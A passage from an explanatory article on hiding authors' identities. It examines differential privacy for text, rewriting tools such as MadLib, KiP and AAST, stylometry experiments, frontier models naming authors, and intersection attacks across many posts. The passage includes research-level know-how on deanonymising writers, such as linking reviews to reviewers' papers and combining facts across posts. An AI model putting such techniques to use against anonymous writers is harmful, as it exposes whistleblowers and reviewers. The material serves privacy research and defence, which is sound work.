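The restored texts were more fluent and nearly always closer in meaning to the originals. Restoration had a less consistent effect on how often attackers identified the right author. The table shows how often they did so for texts altered by MadLib, before and after GPT-4o mini restored them. The Yelp reviews had ten possible authors. The emails came from 28 employees of Enron, an energy company whose messages became public during an investigation.

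| Texts and ε per word | Static attacker, before → after | Adaptive attacker, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Yelp, 1 | 20% → 11% | 73.5% → 26% |
| Yelp, 10 | 34% → 32% | 76% → 51% |
| Yelp, 20 | 56% → 52% | 84% → 76.5% |
| Enron, 1 | 7% → 10% | 21% → 13% |
| Enron, 10 | 12% → 23% | 28% → 25.5% |
| Enron, 20 | 15% → 29% | 33% → 31% |

Reconstruction roughly doubled the static attacker's success on Enron emails at the two larger budgets, probably because the restored emails looked more like the originals the attacker had trained on. But it made the adaptive attacker less successful throughout, presumably because GPT-4o mini smoothed over habits that the noise had left, such as each author's pattern of function words.

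Meisenbacher and colleagues therefore suggest that authors run this step themselves before publishing. It uses no extra privacy budget, as long as the model receives only the altered text. An adaptive attacker succeeds 26% of the time if the author publishes only the restored version, but 73.5% of the time if the author publishes MadLib's raw output, because the attacker can then ignore the restored version.

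However, the reviews lose most of their meaning at that setting. The restored Yelp reviews scored 0.24 for similarity to the originals, on a scale where 1 means identical in meaning. 1-Diffractor, another word-level tool in the study, preserved more meaning. At its strictest setting, the restored reviews scored 0.65, but the adaptive attacker still identified the right author 81% of the time.

The mathematical guarantee still holds, and it limits language models as much as anyone else. The restored texts show only that privacy budgets of this size can let through a great deal of information about both the meaning and the author.

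### A guarantee that hides the message too

The main objection to differential privacy for text is that its definition doesn't distinguish an author's style from what the text says. Its limit applies to any two texts, including a review that recommends accepting a paper and one that recommends rejecting it. With a small ε, both reviews must produce any given output with almost the same probability, so the editor can learn little about what the reviewer thought.

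The formula for authors also limits how well readers can recover a message. Suppose a reviewer could have sent any of m equally likely messages. A reader's chance of working out the right one from the output is at most e^ε / (e^ε + m − 1). For a yes-or-no vote, m is 2. Differential privacy works well for votes because an ε of about 2.2 lets the reader be right 90% of the time, while nobody could name one of 100 voters with a probability above about 8%.

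A review contains much more information than a vote. Ten independent yes-or-no points allow 1,024 possible messages. Recovering the right one 90% of the time requires an ε of at least 9.1, which raises the upper limit on the chance of naming the author from among 100 candidates to 99%. A few hundred words of free text can contain many more than ten such points, and each review by the same person would use up a separate privacy budget. A readable paraphrase that keeps most of the detail must therefore have an ε far too large to guarantee anything about its author. Better engineering can't change this, because it follows from the definition of differential privacy.

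Such a paraphrase doesn't necessarily expose its author. If all 100 people could have made the same ten points, knowing the points wouldn't help anyone choose among them. But ε covers everything the text reveals, without separating what the author meant to tell readers from the author's writing habits.

### Protecting only differences in style

One reply is to limit the guarantee to texts with similar meanings. *Generalised Differential Privacy for Text Document Processing* (Fernandes, Dras and McIver, 2018) proposes a version of this, applying the metric relaxation to whole documents with a measure of how far apart two documents are in meaning. Documents with nearly the same meaning must produce nearly the same outputs, while documents on different topics may produce different ones. If an observer can't tell from the output which of two authors' documents was the input, the observer can't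 tell which of them wrote it.

Their measure treats a document as a bag of words, which records how often each word occurs but not the word order. It pairs each word in one bag with a word in the other in the way that minimises the average distance between their embeddings. The distance between "President, greets, press, Chicago" and "Chief, speaks, media, Illinois" is 2.816, while the distance from the first bag to "Chef, breaks, cooking, record" is 4.121. Fernandes and colleagues prove that adding noise to each word independently satisfies their definition for bags of the same size, with a limit of e^(ε × N × distance) for bags of N words.

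Those distances are in the right order, but their sizes show how much the guarantee depends on the choice of measure. Suppose we want the first two bags to produce any given output with probabilities within a factor of 2.7, equivalent to ε = 1 under the strict definition. The same setting then limits the factor for the President and the chef to 4.3. If those two were equally likely to be the original, a reader who saw the output could never be more than 81% sure whether the original was about politics or cooking. Under this measure, we can't hide the differences between two ways of reporting an event without also hiding most of what the event was.

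The theorem also doesn't fully cover published writing. It applies only to bags with the same number of words, and a bag of words isn't readable prose. Fernandes and colleagues removed function words before adding noise, although they note that these words are characteristic of authors. They state that the results would hold with the function words left in.

A proof for readable text would have to start with an exact definition of when two texts mean the same thing. If Ana, Ben and Cara, the colleagues from the six-author example, each wanted to report that a hospital ward had only one nurse last Tuesday night, the definition would have to treat their three complaints as equivalent, along with every other way of making the same complaint. It would also have to specify whether Ben's angry tone is part of his meaning or his style.

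The tool would then have to produce each possible output with nearly the same probability from all of those versions. It could do this by reducing each complaint to a fixed set of facts, such as the ward, the date and the number of nurses, and writing the published version from those facts alone. If the three complaints gave the same facts, their outputs would have exactly the same probabilities, so the style guarantee would be perfect (ε = 0) even at an ordinary temperature, and the text could be fluent.

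It is hard to prove that equivalent texts will be reduced to the same facts. A language model's summary of Ben's complaint might list his points in his order, or keep one of his words. SEAMS starts with such a summary but doesn't prove this. Adding noise to the summary could hide small differences, but only if someone first proved a limit on how much the summaries of two equivalent texts can differ. An average over test examples isn't enough, because the guarantee has to hold for even the most unusual writer. A form with tick-boxes avoids the problem because the author reduces the complaint to facts, but it allows only the complaints its designer thought of.

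Even with a complete proof, an attacker could still use the facts. If last Tuesday's rota makes Ana three times as likely as Ben to have written the complaint, a style guarantee of ε = 1 would keep the published text from raising those odds above about eight to one.

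## Does rewriting in a common style hide the author?

Differential privacy can't give readable text a useful guarantee, so the case for rewriting depends on experiments. In nearly all of them, attackers recognise fewer authors after a rewrite, but the size of the drop varies widely. When Desai and colleagues used one rewriter on several kinds of writing, it reduced the attacking models' correct answers by nearly two-thirds on one kind and by only a tenth on another.

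### History: disguise by hand and by machine translation

In *Adversarial Stylometry*, Brennan, Afroz and Greenstadt (2012) asked 45 people with no training in stylometry to hide their writing style. Each person supplied at least 6,500 words of formal writing, such as school essays and work reports, and then wrote about 500 words describing their neighbourhood while trying to hide who they were. They also read an extract from *The Road* and described a day in their life in the style of its author, the novelist Cormac McCarthy. The task took about an hour.

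The best of three classifiers matched ordinary passages to the 45 authors with about 83% accuracy. On the disguised descriptions it did somewhat better than chance, and the other two did no better. When the researchers added McCarthy to the list of candidates, the classifiers attributed up to 67% of the imitations to him. Many people had hidden their style by simplifying it, with shorter words and sentences.

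Machine translation worked much less well. Brennan and colleagues used Google's and Bing's translators to translate passages by 12 people into German, Japanese or both, and then back into English. Translating into one language and back typically reduced accuracy from about 65% to 50% for two of the classifiers, and from 85% to 75% for the third. It also damaged the meaning. A sentence by McCarthy came back from Japanese as "But things are there forever remember what you put in your head".

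The results for manual disguise overstated its effect. For the 83% figure, Brennan and colleagues cut each person's documents into passages of about 500 words, so the classifier could often learn from other passages on the same subject, or even from the same document. The disguised essays were all on a new subject. Some of the drop in accuracy therefore came from the change of subject.

Wang, Juola and Riddell (2022) corrected this in *Reproduction and Replication of an Adversarial Stylometry Experiment*. They randomly assigned 65 new people to describe their neighbourhood while disguising their style, imitating McCarthy or writing normally. With ten candidates, the classifier identified about 40% of the people who wrote normally and about 20% of those who used either kind of disguise. An hour's work by an amateur therefore raised the effective set size from about 2.5 to about 5, out of a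 possible 10. These figures are rough because each group had only 17 to 27 people.

Translation had improved by the time of the second experiment. Essays translated into Japanese and back with a newer version of Google's translator were about as hard to attribute as the imitations, and their meaning rarely changed much. But the translator sometimes left misspellings, such as "optomistic", in the output. According to Wang and colleagues, another team found in 2014 that paying strangers to rewrite a text hid the author better than translation did and kept more of the meaning.

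All these attackers were static. Zhai, Rusert and colleagues (2022) tested adaptive ones in *A Girl Has A Name, And It's ... Adversarial Authorship Attribution for Deobfuscation*, using 100 posts by each of 15 bloggers. They disguised the posts with two automatic tools. DS-PAN simplifies sentences by fixed rules, such as expanding contractions and deleting bracketed remarks. Mutant-X changes a text step by step, guided by a classifier's probability for the true author and a check on the meaning. The classifier identified the author of 76.7% of the original posts, compared with 6.7% expected from guessing.

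| What the attacker trained on | Accuracy on DS-PAN's output | Accuracy on Mutant-X's output |
|---|---|---|
| Original posts | 50.7% | 44.3% |
| Output of both tools | 63.9% | 69.0% |
| Output of the tool the author used | 68.6% | 75.7% |

An attacker who knew which tool the author had used regained more than two-thirds of the lost accuracy when the tool was DS-PAN, and nearly all of it when the tool was Mutant-X. Mutant-X had searched for changes that fooled one classifier as it was then. Once trained on such changes, the classifier could learn what each blogger's altered posts looked like. An attacker who knew only that the author had used one of the two tools still regained at least half of the lost accuracy.

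### What current rewriters achieve

Ordinary paraphrasing can leave an author's style intact, as *Aggregation-Aware Synthetic Text Generation Against Authorship Re-Identification* (2026) points out. Newer tools therefore tell a language model which stylistic habits to remove. In *I Am No One*, Khan, He and colleagues (2026) had a small model read five samples of a person's writing and describe their sentence length, vocabulary, tone and punctuation. The model then rewrote the person's other texts to suppress those habits while keeping the meaning.

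The tests used posts by ten bloggers and Google reviews by nine frequent reviewers in Illinois. The attackers were classifiers trained on the original texts. Their scores combine precision and recall on a scale from 0 to 100, and guessing would score about 10. The similarity figures are automatic estimates of how much of the meaning survived, where 1 is a perfect match.

| Rewriting method | Attacker's score, blogs | Similarity, blogs | Attacker's score, reviews | Similarity, reviews |
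|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66 | 1 | 77 | 1 |
| Llama, plain paraphrase | 37 | 0.75 | 29 | 0.79 |
| Llama, told to write neutrally | 24 | 0.69 | 23 | 0.75 |
| Llama, given a profile of the author's style | 26 | 0.70 | 21 | 0.71 |
| MiniCPM, given a profile of the author's style | 49 | 0.82 | 48 | 0.89 |

A simple instruction to write neutrally hid authors about as well as a profile, which gives each writer a different instruction. This helps anyone building an anonymity set, because every member can use the same neutral instruction. With different instructions, the output might vary with the habits the profile is supposed to hide, as happened with Anonymouth.

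The choice of model mattered much more. MiniCPM, which is about the same size as Llama, kept more of the meaning, but the attacker still scored nearly 50. Llama hid authors better partly because it changed more. In one example, it turned an "article on human stupidity" into a "piece about human behavior patterns", which removed the blogger's bluntness but also made the article's subject vaguer. Khan and colleagues acknowledge that they can't use their scores to distinguish hidden style from lost content.

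They also retrained the attacker on rewritten reviews, which raised its score from 21 to 35. It scored 77 on the originals, so the tool kept about three-quarters of its effect. The tool did much better than DS-PAN or Mutant-X, and better than ChatGPT's paraphrases in Utpala and colleagues' tests. But 35 is still about three times the score expected from guessing, and the test used a small classifier and a short list of candidates.

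To test rewriting against frontier models, Desai and colleagues asked Gemini 4 Argon to make each author's style less identifiable while preserving the content and meaning. It rewrote every text twice. Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon then tried to name the author without a list of candidates.

| Texts | Attacker | Named before | Named after | Share of correct answers lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Privately contributed reviews | Both models | about 41% | about 15% | 63% |
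| Signed journal reviews | Both models | 21–24% | 15% | about a third |
| Reddit comments | Opus 5.5 | 16.8% | 10.4% | 38% |
| Reddit comments | Gemini 4 Argon | 10.0% | 6.9% | 31% |
| Stories | Gemini 4 Argon | 18.6% | 15.8% | 15% |
| Research papers | Opus 5.5 | 34.7% | 31.4% | 10% |

Rewriting helped most with the private reviews, where it raised the effective set size from about 2.4 to 6.6. For papers, the size rose only from 2.9 to 3.2. But the reviews were also the narrowest sample, because all 398 came from six people, four of them co-authors of the study, and two of the six wrote at least 174 of them.

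Rewriting protected well-known writers least. Opus 5.5 rated itself very familiar with the writers of 34 of the stories. It named 32 of them from the originals and an average of 27.5 from the rewrites. Desai and colleagues didn't run Fable 5.2 on the rewrites, but it would probably have done better on most of these texts, since it beat both attackers on the originals.

Letting a model write the text from the start may hide the author better. Pangram, a program that detects AI-generated text, flagged 770 of the 1,559 signed journal reviews. The models could name the reviewer for only 1–4% of the flagged reviews, while Opus 5.5 named the reviewer for 28% of the rest. However, different people wrote the two groups, and those who used AI may have been less well known. A model that writes a whole review may also supply some of the opinions, which would make the reviewer harder to identify partly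 because the review leaves out what they think.

### Why a classifier and a frontier model can disagree

A defence that defeats a small classifier may barely affect a frontier model, and the reverse is also possible. Khan and colleagues used classifiers in their main tests, and Desai and colleagues used only large language models, so their results don't contradict each other.

A small classifier learns whatever separates the authors in its training set, which might be how often each one uses exclamation marks. Once a rewriter removes those marks, the text no longer resembles the training data, and the classifier may fail even though other traces of the author remain. Its low score therefore doesn't establish that the author is hidden. In *Occluded Oculus*, Dilworth (2026) fooled a classifier most effectively with invisible characters, look-alike letters and altered spellings, most of which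 an attacker could undo by cleaning up the text.

A frontier model depends less on such details. It can follow an argument, recognise an unusual opinion and recall who has expressed it before.

But a frontier model without a list of candidates can name only people it learned about in training. If an employee who has never published anything wrote an anonymous complaint, the model would fail to name them whether or not they had rewritten it, so its failure would be no evidence that the rewriting worked. An employer with several hundred of the employee's emails could train a classifier to recognise their writing. The Google reviewers in Khan and colleagues' test had written about 440 reviews each, which gave the classifier plenty to learn from.

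Equal scores from the two kinds of attacker would also not mean equal protection, because the scores start from different baselines. An attacker choosing among ten people gets about 10% right by guessing. An attacker who could name anyone in the world would almost never guess right, so naming 15% of authors after a rewrite means a lot of identifying information has survived.

### Style, subject and habits of thought

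The information that survives a rewrite could be leftover style or content. In *ECHO*, Wang and Luo (2026) measured the two separately. Their system, ECHO, takes a peer review and searches for the reviewer's own paper. If it finds the paper, the reviewer's anonymity set shrinks to that paper's authors. This risk arises because many conferences require people who submit papers to review other people's. Some also publish the anonymous papers, the reviews and the authors' replies to their reviewers.

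The test used 298 signed reviews published by journals, with the names removed. The median review had 414 candidate papers from the same broad area of research. Software compared content by looking for similar meanings and shared terms in the review and in each candidate's title, abstract and reply. It compared style using a neural network trained to recognise authors and counts of features such as punctuation and function words. Before counting, it replaced nouns, adjectives, numbers and most other revealing words with a placeholder. A language model then compared the review with the 20 best candidates and adjusted their order.

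Wang and Luo had a model rewrite the reviews in two ways. The light version corrected the grammar and improved clarity but kept most of the wording. The heavy version put everything into neutral, formal academic English while preserving every point.

| Version of the review | Reviewer's paper ranked first | Reviewer's paper in the top ten | Information from content | Information from style |
|---|---|---|---|---|
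| Original | 34.6% | 63.4% | 1.12 bits | 0.43 bits |
| Light rewrite | 22.1% | 56.7% | 1.12 bits | 0.37 bits |
| Heavy rewrite | 20.5% | 49.7% | 1.09 bits | 0.17 bits |
| Random ranking | 0.5% | 5.3% | 0 | 0 |

The information figures measure how much better than guessing the attacker does. If there are N candidates and the attacker gives the right one a probability P, the gain is

log₂ N + log₂ P

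A blind guess gives each of N candidates a probability of 1/N and counts as zero bits of information. Each bit gained doubles the probability of the right candidate, so identifying one candidate among 414 with certainty would take about 8.7 bits. On average, style clues multiplied that probability by about 1.35 in the original reviews and by 1.13 after heavy rewriting. Content clues multiplied it by about 2.2 before rewriting and 2.1 after. Heavy rewriting removed 60% of the measured information from style and only 3% of the information from content.

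The light rewrite hardly changed either measure, but it cut the share of correct first guesses by more than a third. The measures come from the software comparisons, while the final ranking also depends on the language model, which read the full text. Correcting grammar and punctuation may have removed small slips that the language model had been using. If so, even a basic clean-up is worth doing, though the reviewer's own paper still came first for more than a fifth of the reviews.

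ECHO's attacker wasn't trained on rewritten reviews, and one that was might recover some of the lost style. The division between style and content is also imperfect. Wang and Luo tested three other neural networks that are supposed to recognise style, and all three lost most of their accuracy without the revealing words. One was LUAR, the strongest attacker in the SEAMS tests. Much of what LUAR detects must therefore be subject matter, so its continued success against a rewriter doesn't prove that the author's style survived.

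Content survives rewriting because the rewriter is instructed to keep it. One reviewer in the collection discussed DRIMSeq, DEXSeq and SUPPA2, which are programs for analysing gene activity, and named them again in a reply about their own paper. A rewriter could make the review's style bland, but removing those names would make it useless to the people who have to act on it.

How much content reveals about the author depends on who chose the subject. Researchers choose the subjects of their own papers, and often only a few people work on the same problem. Desai and colleagues tested this with 34 recent papers on language technology, all apparently written by people. They gave Opus 5.5 either five keywords or the title and abstract, and asked it to name two researchers who worked on the problem, one senior and one early in their career. They told the model they were not asking who wrote the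 paper.

| What Opus 5.5 received | Papers for which it named a co-author |
|---|---|
| Five keywords | 12% |
| Title and abstract | 53% |
| Full text, asked for the author | 76% |

An attacker who knows only the detailed subject of a paper can therefore name one of its authors about half the time. This explains why paraphrasing papers did so little to hide who wrote them. The increase from 53% to 76% doesn't measure how much style contributes, because a full paper also contains references, methods and results. An abstract contains some style too, and the model had two guesses from the abstract but only one from the full text. With 34 papers, each one changes the result by about three percentage points.

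Peer reviewers have less choice of subject than paper authors because an editor or conference usually sends them the paper, and its title and abstract rarely reveal who the reviewer is. Style probably matters more in identifying reviewers, which would help to explain why rewriting protected them better than it protected paper authors.

Even when a review is rewritten in a common style, the reviewer still chooses what to say about the paper. Desai and colleagues compared Fable 5.2's explanations for 5,000 of the ICML reviews and found that its answers were more often right when it cited references to earlier work, and less often right when it cited the review's layout. For a signed review in a Nature journal, it cited the reviewer's self-description as "primarily a wellbeing researcher", a specialist reading of a debate about income and happiness, and British spelling. A rewriter could easily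 change the spelling, but it would keep the specialist argument unless told otherwise.

Some of these clues are habits of thought, which are neither style in the usual sense nor facts about the author. A person may always ask what would happen if everyone followed a proposal, or may habitually explain politics with examples from engineering. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, attributed the result of an authorship challenge in July 2026 to recognition of his habits of thought. One writer's impression can't establish which clues mattered, and he has published far more than most people. But his explanation fits the other evidence, because such habits would survive any rewrite that kept the argument.

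Rewriters could disrupt some of an author's habits without losing any of the points. ECHO's heavy rewrite kept every point in its original order, so a reviewer who always began with the statistics would still have begun with them. A tool could instead sort everyone's comments by the page of the paper they referred to. Neither experiment tried this, so it isn't clear how much it would help.

### Rewriters that make the content vaguer

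A tool can also rewrite content that gives the author away. Robin Staab and colleagues developed a method that uses a language model as an attacker to infer personal details about a text's author, such as age, location and occupation. A model then rewrites the passages that gave those details away, usually by making them less specific, and the process repeats. For example, "After my night shift on the children's ward" might become "after work".

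This approach is suited to countering attacks like Lermen and colleagues', because posts that no longer mention a job or a city give the attacker fewer facts to match. It also improves on older software that deletes only names, addresses and telephone numbers, because a language model can detect when a remark about the weather and a local festival reveals a city.

However, a reader who can't tell a writer's age or home town from a story could still recognise the writer. Like k-anonymity, hiding personal details protects only what is on a list. A reviewer's favourite objection reveals no age, location or occupation, so a tool that looks only for those would leave it in.

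Vague details can also become specific again when combined. *Aggregation-Aware Synthetic Text Generation Against Authorship Re-Identification* cites research in which attackers recovered hidden details from background knowledge, searches and the surrounding text. "A member of staff" could be any of a hospital's employees, but if the next sentence describes a drug dose that only nurses would have checked, an attacker can rule out most of them.

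The hardest details to remove are the ones the author wants to report. Suppose a nurse complains that the children's ward had only one nurse last Tuesday night, and 12 people could have known this. Perfect style normalisation would make those 12 people equally likely authors, but it couldn't add anyone to the group. Changing "last Tuesday night" to "one night this month" might expand the group to 60, but the hospital could no longer check the complaint against a single night's rota.

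## What happens when one account publishes many texts?

Suppose 12 people could have written the nurse's complaint about one night, and the nurse then complains about another night. Perhaps 15 people could have known about the second incident, but only three of them are among the first 12. Anyone who realises that the same person wrote both complaints has three suspects left, even if a tool has removed every trace of the nurse's style.

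Researchers who work on anonymity networks call this an intersection attack. Each observation t gives the attacker a set Aₜ of people who could have sent the message, and the attacker keeps only the people who are in every set so far:

Iₜ = A₁ ∩ A₂ ∩ … ∩ Aₜ

*A traffic analysis attack against Introduction Protocol and Onion Services* (2026) explains that each anonymity set may be too large to identify anyone, but the overlap between sets never grows as more are added. The attack succeeds if the sender is in every set and everyone else is missing from at least one. According to *The Cost of Stability* (2026), an empty overlap means the attacker missed the target at least once.

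Wolinsky, Syta and Ford (2013), in *Hang With Your Buddies to Resist Intersection Attacks*, imagine Alice, who blogs under a pseudonym about corruption in her city and always connects through Tor. An official she has criticised guesses that the blogger is local and asks a friend at the city's internet provider for help. The friend looks up which customers were online when each post appeared. Thousands may have been online for any one post, but sooner or later every customer except Alice will have been offline for at least one. Wolinsky and colleagues didn't know of a case exactly like this, but they note that investigators exposed the affair between the CIA director David Petraeus and his biographer, Paula Broadwell, by comparing hotel guest lists, internet addresses and email accounts.

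Quiet periods also help the attacker. Suppose a blog belongs to either Dana or Erik, and its owner posts nothing on 80% of the days they are online. A quiet day when Dana is online and Erik isn't makes Dana a little less likely to be the owner, because she could have posted but didn't. After ten such days, the probability that she owns the blog has fallen from 50% to about 10%. Similarly, if a suspect nearly always complains about small sample sizes, a long run of reviews that never mention sample size is evidence that someone else wrote those reviews.

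### How much does each new post reveal?

A username links all of an account's posts, so each post can narrow the same set of possible authors. If each post revealed one new bit of information about the author, enough to rule out half of the remaining candidates, 20 posts would single out one person among a million, because 2²⁰ is about 1.05 million.

Even a good rewriter would only delay identification. In Wang and Luo's test, a heavily rewritten review still revealed about 0.17 bits of information about who wrote it through style and 1.09 bits through content. If every review added that much new information, an attacker would need nearly 120 reviews to find one person in a million by style, but fewer than 20 by content.

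But real posts aren't independent. If British spelling in the first post rules out everyone who uses American spelling, the same spelling in the next 19 posts rules out hardly anyone else. Similarly, someone who has mentioned working nights on a children's ward reveals little more by mentioning a hospital car park. An attacker who counted each repetition as new evidence would become far too confident and might accuse an innocent person who shares the author's habits.

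More posts can still help an attacker measure a habit that a single post barely shows. If one suspect uses two semicolons per 1,000 words and another uses six, they would use 0.4 and 1.2 on average in a 200-word post, so a post with one semicolon hardly favours either of them. Over 16 such posts, they would use about 6 and 19, which are hard to confuse. Once the attacker knows the rate well, more posts add little. If one writer in 50 has the same rate, that rate alone can't narrow a crowd of a million to fewer than 20,000.

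An account's anonymity set shrinks faster when its posts reveal more distinct habits and facts. Someone who posts about work, family, health and politics will usually become identifiable sooner than someone who posts the same number of times about chess openings. Lermen and colleagues' attacks on whole account histories relied on this variety.

### Privacy budgets add up

Differential privacy also weakens as one account publishes more texts. If an account publishes one text with a privacy budget of ε₁ and another with ε₂, the two together have a budget of ε₁ + ε₂. *Spend Your Budget Wisely* (2025) applies this rule, called composition, to the words in a text, the sentences in a document and the documents by one user.

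With ε = 1 for each post, the factor of e multiplies from post to post and reaches e¹⁶, or about 8.9 million, after 16 posts. The formula for authors then gives these upper limits on an attacker's confidence in the right name:

| Posts at ε = 1 each | Total ε | Highest possible probability, 100 authors | Highest possible probability, 1 million authors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2.7% | 0.0003% |
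| 4 | 4 | 36% | 0.005% |
| 8 | 8 | 97% | 0.3% |
| 16 | 16 | 99.999% | 90% |

These limits describe the worst case, but a guarantee has to hold even then, so it ensures almost no anonymity for 16 posts in a crowd of 100.

Working tools reach such totals much sooner. In *With Privacy, Size Matters* (2025), the strictest setting for DP-Prompt uses about 1.14 per token, so a 14-token sentence uses about 16.

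In Apple's collection of usage data from Mac computers, a small privacy budget per item could add up to a large total. *Privacy Loss in Apple's Implementation of Differential Privacy on MacOS 10.12* (2017) reports that each item had a budget of 1 or 2, but the system allowed a total of up to 16 a day across four uses, including learning new words and popular emojis. The system renewed this daily budget, so the total over 30 days could reach 480.

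A writing tool could instead set a lifetime limit. But an author publishing 16 posts with a total budget of 1 would have only 1/16 for each. At that setting, even if a post only answered a yes-or-no question, readers could work out the intended answer at most 52% of the time.

### From one Reddit comment to sixteen

Bao and Carpuat (2024), in *Keep It Private*, measured how much extra posts help an attacker. They used LUAR, the 2021 neural network also used to attack SEAMS, to search for each of 100 Reddit users among 68,000 authors. With one unaltered comment from the user and one from each candidate, LUAR's top eight guesses included the right author 2% of the time. With 16 comments from the user and 16 from each candidate, this rose to 93%. Eight random guesses would include the right author about 0.01% of the time.

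The 2% figure is out of date as a measure of what one comment reveals, because Fable 5.2 named the user behind 31% of recent Reddit comments of at least 200 words without being given a list. The rise to 93% still shows that an attacker who almost always fails with one short text may usually succeed with 16.

Bao and Carpuat also trained small language models to rewrite comments. The training rewarded rewrites that LUAR scored as unlike the original, as long as they kept the meaning and the grammar. One version of this tool, KiP, reduced LUAR's success rate to 0% with one comment and 4% with 16.

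This is weak evidence that KiP solves the problem of many posts, because KiP was trained to fool LUAR. Just putting the comments in lower case and tidying their spaces and punctuation cut LUAR's success from 93% to 30%. A simpler attack, which compared short sequences of characters to test whether two collections had the same author, did better against KiP. KiP's rewriting gave some protection against this attack when it had two or four comments to work with, but none when it had eight.

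### Choosing rewrites for a whole account

Most rewriters treat each text separately. They may leave the same faint habit in every post, too weak to notice in one but clear in 16. In *Aggregation-Aware Synthetic Text Generation Against Authorship Re-Identification*, published in August 2026, Ma, Squicciarini and Rajtmajer try to prevent this by choosing the rewrites together. Their method, AAST, divides each user's posts into two bundles of equal size, which could stand for two accounts belonging to one person. It then tries to stop an attacker from matching them:

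1. **Abstraction.** A summarising model writes ten less specific versions of each post. Software scores them for how well they keep the meaning and the positive or negative tone, and picks one.
2. **Generation.** A language model writes four candidate posts from the chosen version, with instructions to vary the sentence structure and vocabulary.
3. **Preselection.** The software discards the two candidates most similar to the original post.
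4. **Bundle selection.** Starting from a provisional choice for every post, the software goes through the posts one at a time. It tries each remaining candidate in its place and scores the whole bundle.
5. **Refinement.** If the scores are almost equal, the software picks the candidate that gives the two bundles fewer sequences of characters in common.

The score in step 4 is

L(c) = α × s_partner(c) − (1 − α) × s_crowd(c)

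Here c is the candidate, and lower scores are better. LUAR turns each bundle into an embedding. The term s_partner is the similarity between the bundle containing c and the same user's other bundle, while s_crowd is the average similarity between the bundle containing c and the eight most similar bundles by other users. The weight α is 0.6, so reducing similarity to the user's other bundle counts somewhat more than increasing similarity to the crowd.

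Suppose one candidate has a partner similarity of 0.80 and a crowd similarity of 0.70, so its score is 0.48 − 0.28 = 0.20. A second has similarities of 0.70 and 0.60, so its score is 0.42 − 0.24 = 0.18. The software would choose the second, lower-scoring candidate, although it makes the bundle less like other people's.

With two candidates for each of 32 posts, a user's bundles could be put together in about 4.3 billion ways. Going through the posts once takes at most 64 comparisons, which is practical, but it may miss the best combination.

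Because of its crowd term, AAST comes closer to providing an anonymity set than tools that only move a text away from its author's style. But the term rewards similarity to neighbours without requiring that the attacker see them as equally likely authors, so it doesn't guarantee a minimum set size. Ma and colleagues also warn that it could lead an attacker to blame one of those neighbours.

### Results as the bundles grow

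The main tests used 250 Reddit users who had posted about financial hardship and 250 bloggers from a 2004 collection. Each bundle contained 1 to 16 posts by one user. For each bundle, LUAR ranked the 250 users by how similar their other bundles were to it. The table shows how often the correct Reddit user ranked in the top eight. Mistral-Small and Phi-4 are the language models that wrote the candidates.

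| Version of the posts | 1 post | 4 posts | 8 posts | 16 posts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 46% | 98% | 100% | 100% |
| KiP | 18% | 64% | 86% | 98% |
| JAMDEC | 8% | 27% | 42% | 75% |
| AAST, Phi-4, without steps 4 and 5 | 15% | 36% | 53% | 75% |
| AAST, Phi-4 | 4% | 12% | 32% | 61% |
| AAST, Mistral-Small | 3% | 9% | 28% | 64% |
| Random guessing | 3% | 3% | 3% | 3% |

Choosing the rewrites together helped, since removing steps 4 and 5 raised the attacker's success at every size. Choosing them together also barely changed the automatic scores for meaning and grammar. JAMDEC, which builds new sentences around keywords from the original, lost much more of the meaning. A fourth tool, RUPTA, uses a language model to anonymise each text separately, and LUAR still found 98–100% of its users with 16 posts.

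AAST's advantage shrinks as the bundles grow, though. With one post, LUAR did no better than chance against the Phi-4 version. With 16, its average score for ranking the right user (1 for first place, 1/2 for second, and so on) was 0.40, so the effective set size was at least 2.5. That is larger than the original posts' set size of about 1, but very small for a crowd of 250. On the blogs, the right user ranked in the top eight 61–66% of the time with AAST and 16 posts.

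KiP's 98% is far higher than the 4% that Bao and Carpuat reported. The new test had far fewer candidates, and it compared rewritten posts with other rewritten posts, while Bao and Carpuat compared rewritten comments with unaltered ones. A tool can make someone's writing look unlike their old writing and still change it in much the same way every time. An adaptive attacker can easily set up the new test, which is harder for the tool to pass.

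LUAR also helped to choose AAST's rewrites, so Ma and colleagues tested other attackers that weren't used in the selection. One counted short sequences of characters and words. When each bundle held 16 Reddit posts, it ranked the right user in its top eight for 22–26% of the bundles AAST had rewritten, compared with 79% of the originals. This makes it less likely that AAST's rewrites work only against LUAR.

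Another test measured whether an attacker could match articles and tweets by the same writer, using 500 journalists at the New York Times, the Guardian and the Times of India. AAST rewrote either the tweets or the articles, and the attacker had the other set. An attacker designed for such comparisons ranked the right journalist first for 0.9–2.2% of the texts AAST rewrote, compared with 0.2% for random guessing. The rate was 2.2–5.1% for KiP and 1.5–2.2% for JAMDEC. The published results don't include a score for unaltered texts, so we can't tell how much of the protection came from rewriting and how much from the difficulty of matching tweets to articles. The rewritten tweets also scored only 15–18 out of 100 for keeping the original meaning, partly because many tweets contained little except usernames and links.

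### What AAST leaves open

AAST's mathematical guarantee covers only the choice of summary. In an optional version of step 1, the software adds random noise to the scores before it picks a summary. Ma and colleagues prove that this choice satisfies a form of differential privacy if the list of summaries is fixed. They state that the proof doesn't cover the summaries themselves, the candidate posts or the published text. If every summary mentions the children's ward, choosing among them at random won't hide it. In practice, the noise still lowered LUAR's success on 16 Reddit posts from 61% to 53% at the strictest setting.

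A larger gap is that the attackers were all specialised classifiers or embedding models. None was a frontier model that could read 16 posts and reason about who might have written them. AAST tries to keep the facts in the posts, and such a model could use them. In one published example, a user's four posts describe a parent's illness, a loss of faith, a stressful job and a friend's troubles. The rewrites change nearly all the wording but still describe all four, and a relative would probably recognise the combination. One rewrite also wrongly says that the father, not the mother, struggled with technology.

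Ma and colleagues leave stronger adaptive attackers to future work, but one of their results suggests how such an attack might work. When they left out preselection and masked usernames, links and similar details, a program that judges whether two bundles have the same author scored 42, where 50 is guessing and 100 is perfect. This means it tended to rate one person's bundles as less alike than two different people's. If this wasn't chance, an attacker who knew about it could reverse the program's answers and score 58. The full method didn't have this problem with 16 posts, but any tool that makes a person's texts less alike risks making them so unusually different that an attacker can link them.

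AAST also chooses all of a user's posts before publishing any of them. This suits a university that wants to release an archive, but a blogger can't change the first post after writing the sixteenth. A tool could choose each new post with the old ones fixed, but it would have fewer combinations to choose from.

### A new name for every text

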